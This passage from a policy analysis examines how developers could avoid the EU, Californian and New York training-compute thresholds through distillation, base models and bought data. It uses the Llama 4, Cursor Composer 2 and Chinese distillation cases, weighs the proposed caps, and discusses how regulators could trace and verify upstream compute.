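| Assumed yearly cost of the duties | Share of a 10^25 run ($10 million) | Share of a 10^26 run ($100 million) |
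|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 1% |
| $3 million | 30% | 3% |
| $10 million | 100% | 10% |

The shares in the middle column are large only relative to a final run, which is a small part of what a leading company spends on research. Much of the compliance work also covers the whole company. A developer with one model above the threshold has already hired the staff and written the safety plan, so it saves little by keeping a second model below. California and New York reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and even $10 million a year in compliance spending is less than 2% of that. A small company about to cross the EU's threshold for the first time has the most to gain from staying below it.

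That company would also be taking a risk. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that uses a training technique outside the current definition of cumulative compute and plans its launch on the assumption that the systemic-risk duties won't apply. If the regulator changes the definition before launch, the provider has to reconsider the whole plan.

### Permission and prohibition

Prior approval adds the cost of waiting and the chance of a refusal. Under a cap, the developer loses everything the larger model would have earned. Roughly, crossing the threshold costs:

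- Reporting duty: C
- Prior approval: C + D + p × V
- Cap: V

C is the cost of compliance, D the cost of delay, p the probability of refusal and V the profit the developer expects from the larger model.

Suppose C and D are $3 million each, p is 10% and V is $50 million. Crossing the threshold then costs $3 million under a reporting duty, $11 million under prior approval and $50 million under a cap. If the developer could stay below the threshold, with an equally good model, by spending an extra $30 million on outside data, doing so would save money only under the cap. These figures are invented, but a cap gives the strongest incentive to stay below the threshold whenever compliance and delay cost little compared with the model's value.

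A trigger matters mainly to developers close to it, whereas a cap restricts the leading developers, which have the most money and the best teacher models. They would also have more reason to file false reports, so a cap needs stricter inspection than a trigger.

### A draft treaty with a cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI, has published a detailed proposal for a cap. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

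The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A run of that size costs about $1 million at the price given earlier. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval. The developer would have to disclose all its training code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to agree in writing. Smaller runs would need no approval.

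The draft treats existing models separately. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people using those with published weights. The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but limits further training. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, and each post-training run is limited to 10^23 FLOP, excluding the compute used for the original training. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, that limit is about 0.3% of the original training compute, which is less than Meta used for one ordinary round of fine-tuning.

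Both limits apply to individual runs, and the draft includes no rule for adding successive runs together. Five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, yet none would exceed the post-training limit. Each would still need approval, so the inspectors could refuse a series that looked like one large project.

The articles on training and restricted research don't mention distillation. Running a teacher model doesn't change its weights, so it isn't a "training run" under the draft's definition, and only the student's training appears to count. Officials could control distillation in runs that need approval, because developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are harder to control. For instance, DeepSeek's training of its 32-billion-parameter student on R1's examples took about a thirteenth of the compute at which a run needs approval.

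Another article restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". This could cover a new technique for splitting up a large run, but whether it covers distillation is less clear, because developers already use distillation for ordinary commercial reasons. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into more efficient training in general. They expect better algorithms would keep increasing capabilities if governments limited only compute, and they cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

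Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a much higher cap, 10^27 FLOP, with a much broader count.

| Question | Scher and colleagues | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on new training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| What counts when a developer fine-tunes an existing model? | The new run only, up to 10^23 FLOP | The base model's training, the fine-tuning and the preparation of its data |
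| What counts when a developer distils a model? | Apparently the student's training only | The student's training and the teacher's |

The broad count removes most of the incentive to use outside models and data, because it includes the compute used to make them. But it would not work with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because even the smallest change to any of the 50 to 100 existing models above that level would be illegal. Scher and colleagues avoid this by restarting the count from zero, which leaves the largest existing models available as teachers. Under a worldwide ban, no one could lawfully train new teachers above the cap, so the supply of large ones would at least stop growing.

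### Llama 4 and its large teacher

No country has adopted such a cap, so developers' actions so far mainly show how they behave under triggers. Meta's Llama 4 family resembles the case of the unreleased teacher. In April 2025 Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training and whose release it later postponed. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled the smaller models from Behemoth.

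The usual formula gives rough totals from the sizes and token counts that Meta published.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Own training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |

Both released models are below the EU's threshold if only their own training counts. Using Behemoth to produce soft labels for all of Maverick's tokens in a separate step would have taken another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and brought Maverick's total to about 1.5 × 10^25. But Epoch AI notes that Maverick was "codistilled", meaning that teacher and student trained together. Behemoth may therefore have produced many of the labels during its own training, and it's unclear which model's total should include that compute.

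There is no public sign that a threshold influenced Meta's choice. The usual commercial reason for distillation, that it produces a model that is cheaper to run, is enough to explain the choice. Meta also had little to gain from keeping Maverick below the EU's threshold, since it had already released Llama 3 405B, which was well above that threshold. And Meta announced Behemoth publicly, which a company trying to conceal a teacher model would not do.

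### Cursor's model on a Chinese base

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long period of further pre-training, mostly on code, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership.

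A Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pre-training came from Moonshot's base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor's own share was therefore about three times Moonshot's, far above the European Commission's one-third limit. Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same base and used 85% of the compute budget for its own further training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

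These shares suggest that Composer 2 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the base model supplied a quarter of the compute, the total exceeds the threshold when the base took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The base, Kimi K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters, so its training would have reached that figure after about 13 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2, from which it developed K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens.

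Cursor said it chose Kimi because it did well on internal tests and runs efficiently. The company also had a commercial reason to own a model, because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but also depends on them as suppliers. Its later plans suggest that it is not trying to stay below the thresholds. Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If Composer 2.5 took more than 10^25 FLOP, the new model will take more than 10^26 and cross the thresholds in California and New York as well.

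### The accusations of 2026

The largest reported use of outside inputs is distillation by Chinese companies, though much of it is disputed. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers, and also had it write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

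OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that month in a letter to a US House committee. In passages quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had moved from copying written reasoning to methods that combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

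The accusations grew during the year. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet found, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation the same month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures don't measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

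China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless and said distillation was a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Calling the technique common and neutral defends its use more than it denies it. Moonshot said in July that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to changes in architecture, not distillation. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI when Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reported on the February claims. Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang's request for comment in June. Most of the evidence for the exchanges comes from the records of Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

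Neither side's public case involves a training-compute threshold. Anthropic says the companies wanted powerful capabilities in less time and at lower cost. Avoiding a compute count would also have been a weak motive. Even if each of the 200 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens and the Claude models had a trillion active parameters, both generous assumptions, generating all the text would have taken 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold, divided among several developers. The help was valuable because of Claude's earlier training, which the EU doesn't count toward a student model's total.

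US chip controls are partly comparable to a cap, because Chinese developers can't get around them just by filing more paperwork. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use overseas computing above roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Because the rule limits hardware rather than training compute, 750 of these chips could still reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume.

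Chinese developers have responded to chip controls much as one would expect under a compute cap, by looking for other sources of computing power and other models to distil. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the companies, reports that Moonshot has sought computing power in Europe. When Anthropic and OpenAI made their models harder to distil, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta. It's unclear how much of the distillation the chip controls caused, since developers with plenty of chips also distil models to save money.

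### Looking for models just below the threshold

If developers were limiting their training to avoid a rule, unusually many models would fall just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Economists call this bunching and look for it in tax data, where incomes sometimes cluster just below the point at which a higher rate begins. No one appears to have published a test for bunching in training compute.

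The available figures don't suggest that developers are deliberately stopping just below the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a developer that wanted as much training as possible without crossing it could have used about twice as much compute. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which suggests that many developers are willing to cross it.

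Erben and colleagues said they saw no evidence of developers combining models to hide compute. This is weak reassurance, because it concerns only one technique and the expert group behind the study finished its work in June 2025, before the EU's duties for these models began to apply. Until those duties applied, developers had little reason to avoid the threshold.

A proper test would compare the number of models on each side of the threshold before and after August 2025, and it would need many models. Suppose that without a rule there would be 20 models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and another 20 between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. If developers cut training on four models in the upper group to get below the threshold, the split would become 24 to 16. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Errors in the compute estimates would make the change even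 harder to detect.

The test could also miss developers that rely on outside inputs. A company that replaced most of its own training with help from a teacher model might report 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold. Researchers could find such cases by looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but they would still have to find out why the developer chose that method. Internal budgets and planning documents would be better evidence of the developer's reasons than benchmark scores.

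## Whether upstream compute can be traced and checked

A counting rule works only if somebody can supply the figures. A developer that uses an outside model or dataset has to report operations that the supplier ran. The developer may know little about the supplier's work, and the regulator may have no power to ask for more information.

### What developers know about their inputs

A developer that downloads a base model can read its parameter count from the file. If the supplier has also published the number of training tokens, the usual formula gives a good estimate of its training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. But the formula covers only the base model's own training. If the base model learned from a teacher model or from synthetic text, the file doesn't show how much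 compute was used to produce the teacher or the text.

A customer of a closed model knows how many tokens it received and what it paid, but usually not how large the model is. When Erben and colleagues wrote their study, DeepSeek was the only developer of a leading reasoning model to have published details of its training methods and compute.

The bill still gives a rough ceiling on the compute used to produce what the customer bought. At the earlier price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP. If the seller doesn't sell below cost, a customer that pays $100,000 has received the results of at most about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the EU's threshold. A bill of $30 million gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold and so can't show whether the compute was below it. For 3 trillion tokens from the 400-billion-parameter teacher in the earlier example, the ceiling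 would be about 12 times the 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP needed to generate them.

A buyer can infer much less about upstream compute from the price of a finished dataset, because the seller can spread the cost over many customers. The buyer can count the tokens but may not know which ones a model generated, or how many others the seller rejected.

### What the AI Act requires suppliers to record

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, with an exemption for free and open-source models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the compute used for training, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption. Authorities can ask to see this documentation.

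Customers have no such right. Annex XII separately lists what a provider must tell companies that build its model into their own AI systems. The list includes the number of parameters but not the training compute. A downstream modifier therefore can't rely on the Act to get the figure it needs for the European Commission's one-third test.

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the supplier of an input is also such a provider, the Commission can ask both companies and compare their answers. Article 91 doesn't cover a firm that only sells text, because selling a dataset doesn't make it a model provider.

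Erben and colleagues list the evidence a provider should submit when it expects a model to cross the threshold, including the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the method of estimating compute, and the planned length of training. None of the items specifically covers compute that a supplier used, so a regulator that wanted to apply the Commission's broad count would have to request that information as well.

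### Comparing estimates of the same training

The two standard estimates, one from the model's design and one from chip records, usually agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the provider had broken the rules. Across the wide range of smaller gaps, the comparison would show little about whether the provider had complied.

If the developer in the earlier example trained the student and produced its soft labels on the same chips but reported only the training, the chip records would show 2.3 times the reported compute. That gap would be a reason to question the developer, but not proof of underreporting. If generating the data took only a quarter as much compute as training, as with phi-4, the gap would be well within the normal error. The comparison can't detect the compute used to produce bought data, because neither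 estimate includes the seller's chips.

To estimate compute from chip records, a regulator also needs to know which number format the chips used. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so assuming the wrong format makes the estimate wrong by about a factor of two. When jobs with different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the faster format, although this may overstate the total. They would also accept averages for a whole cluster, because logs for each chip would be unwieldy and a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes.

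Electricity use provides a third estimate of compute. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours and 10 gigawatt-hours. A regulator could compare the electricity figure with the developer's energy reports. But if all the figures come from the developer, a consistent set of false ones would pass every comparison.

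### Cloud records and whistleblowers

Cloud companies can provide more independent evidence. They already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, and they can measure the data traffic between chips. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for months suggests a large training run. The records give only an upper limit on its size, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work.

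These records are less useful for tracing a purchased dataset. Generating text for sale looks much like answering ordinary customers, so the records might confirm that a seller rented enough chips without showing which text it produced or who trained on it. They can also miss training runs that a developer doesn't declare or splits across several cloud companies.

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need to get help from other governments or enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. These records are weaker evidence if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group.

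Governments could also require cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, or could keep a register of large clusters. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three days. A cluster a tenth as fast would take a month, so a register meant to support that threshold would need a much lower limit.

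Employees may know things that none of these records show, such as why the company bought a dataset instead of generating it. Whistleblower protections would have to cover suppliers' staff too, because the developer's staff may not know how the supplier made the data.

### Clues in the finished model

A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute may have had outside help or just better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly efficiency gain. At that rate, a sixfold compute saving from distillation looks the same as about 20 months of ordinary progress. A regulator should therefore compare models trained at about the same time, and even then treat a high score only as a reason to ask for records.

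Provenance tests look for signs that one model derives from another. They work best when the tester has both models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes a base model's weights only slightly, so a direct comparison can reveal the relationship. If a model is available only through an API, the tester has to compare the models' answers instead.

Distillation is harder to detect. A student trained from random weights may end up with weights unlike its teacher's. Its answers may resemble the teacher's, but so may the answers of an unrelated model trained on web pages that contain the teacher's text. A supplier could look for a hidden statistical pattern from its text in other models, but it would have to put the pattern there beforehand. The pattern may also be faint if the text was a small part of the training data.

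Even a test with a low error rate can produce false matches when there are many possible teachers. Suppose a test wrongly reports a link between two unrelated models 1% of the time, and a regulator compares a new model with 50 possible teachers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%. To bring that down to 1%, the error rate for each comparison would have to be about 0.02%. Even a correct match would identify the teacher but not how many tokens it supplied.

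Some tests look for traces of hardware instead. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese developers can get these chips only by renting or smuggling them. Such evidence may reveal the type of chip used for a model, but not the total amount of compute.

### How the American rental rule follows intermediaries

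Before November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this. A chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give a significant amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there.

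The rule controls access to chips and doesn't count training compute. Its limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains this measure as each chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations, added up over all the chips. The limit equals 758 Nvidia H100s, or about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, chips at the limit would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The earlier figure of five months assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. A customer above the limit can trigger the licence requirement even if it only runs finished models.

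The rule's treatment of intermediaries is more relevant to outside inputs. A chip seller must obtain the checks a data centre has made on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. According to the National Law Review article, this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers elsewhere that train models for a restricted company or provide models to one.

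If a data centre doesn't provide enough information to answer these questions, the rule presumes that the chip seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre also needs permission if it starts serving restricted companies above the limit after the sale, and that linked sites count together.

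However, the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media videos. ChinaTalk warns that a broad reading of this exemption could greatly weaken the rule, and that chips already reach Chinese companies through intermediaries that seem harmless. It estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. In its model, each additional tenth of this rented compute that the rule blocks would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

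The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes the Bureau's earlier advice that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service.

Model-made data would be harder to trace than chips. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and its sale leaves an invoice and often a licence application. But anyone with a dataset can copy it, mix it with other text and pass it on.

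### Remedies, ranked by the information they need

The remedies below start with the one that requires the least new information.

| Remedy | What the buyer must know | What the supplier must know | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding affiliates' compute together | Its owners and its sister companies' work on the model | The same | Who controls each company |
| Default values | The size of the input and whether a model made it | Nothing | Typical compute for each kind of input |
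| Statements about base weights | Which model it started from | The model's total compute and ancestors | Enough to check the supplier's records |
| Statements about data | Which datasets contain model-made text | Which models wrote it and how much they generated | Enough to check records, often abroad |
| General anti-avoidance clause | Its own reasons for the arrangement | Usually nothing | The developer's purpose and what the total would otherwise have been |

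**Affiliates.** Companies know who owns them, so adding up a corporate group's compute takes little technical evidence. If two subsidiaries use 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the same model, the group's total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold. Lawmakers should count only compute used on the same model and its ancestors. Otherwise a group could cross the threshold by training many small, unrelated models.

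They would also have to define an affiliate. The rental rule is based on the ultimate parent. A separate American export rule covers foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed companies, "individually or in aggregate", according to the text on CustomsMobile. Two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 25% would bring a third company under that rule, even though neither controls it alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. Neither definition would cover unrelated companies, such as A and B in the earlier example.

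**Default values.** The European Commission already substitutes a legal threshold when a modifier can't find out a base model's compute. A regulator could similarly set a default for purchased text, for example by assuming that a model with a trillion active parameters wrote it and that the seller kept one token in ten. Each purchased token would then add 2 × 10^13 FLOP to the buyer's total.

At that rate, 5 billion tokens would add 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the EU's threshold, and few buyers would need a better figure. For 3 trillion tokens, the default would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the buyer would have a strong reason to ask the seller for the real figure. The default has to be high, because neither company would want to disclose a real figure that was above it. A high default could be unfair to a developer that unknowingly collected synthetic text from the web, so it should apply only to text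 that the developer knew, or should have known, came from a model.

A supplier can replace the default with a statement based on its own records. For data, the statement should give the total amount of text generated, including rejected samples. In the earlier example, the buyer would then know whether the 3 trillion tokens had taken 2.4 × 10^24 or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate.

For weights, the statement has to list the model's ancestors as well as its total compute. Suppose a developer merges two specialist models, each with a reported total of 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the totals gives 1.5 × 10^25. But if both specialists came from the same base model, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, that sum counts the base twice. Counting it once gives 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. Without the ancestors' names, the developer couldn't tell which total was right.

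Suppliers may regard these figures as trade secrets. A supplier could file them with the regulator and give its customers only a reference number, but customers near a threshold would still need to know whether they had crossed it. If the rule depended only on whether a teacher model was above the threshold, the supplier would only need to tell customers yes or no.

Someone also has to check the statements. A US chip-export rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants to list remote users linked to eight places, including China and Russia, and requires independent laboratories to test every shipment. An auditor could similarly check the statements of suppliers outside the EU, whose records the European Commission might struggle to obtain. If a supplier refused an audit, the buyer would have to use the default.

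Tax laws often include anti-avoidance clauses, which let authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. A similar clause for compute could cover the developer in the earlier structuring example, which bought its data to stay below the threshold. The regulator would count the seller's operations as if the developer had run them.

Such a clause can cover methods that legislators didn't foresee, but it requires the regulator to prove a purpose. That is difficult because distillation also makes models cheaper to run, and a specialist supplier may produce better data. Internal emails or a whistleblower might prove the purpose, but compute records alone rarely would. The regulator would also need to work out what the compute total would have been without the arrangement, which would still require a supplier statement or a default value.
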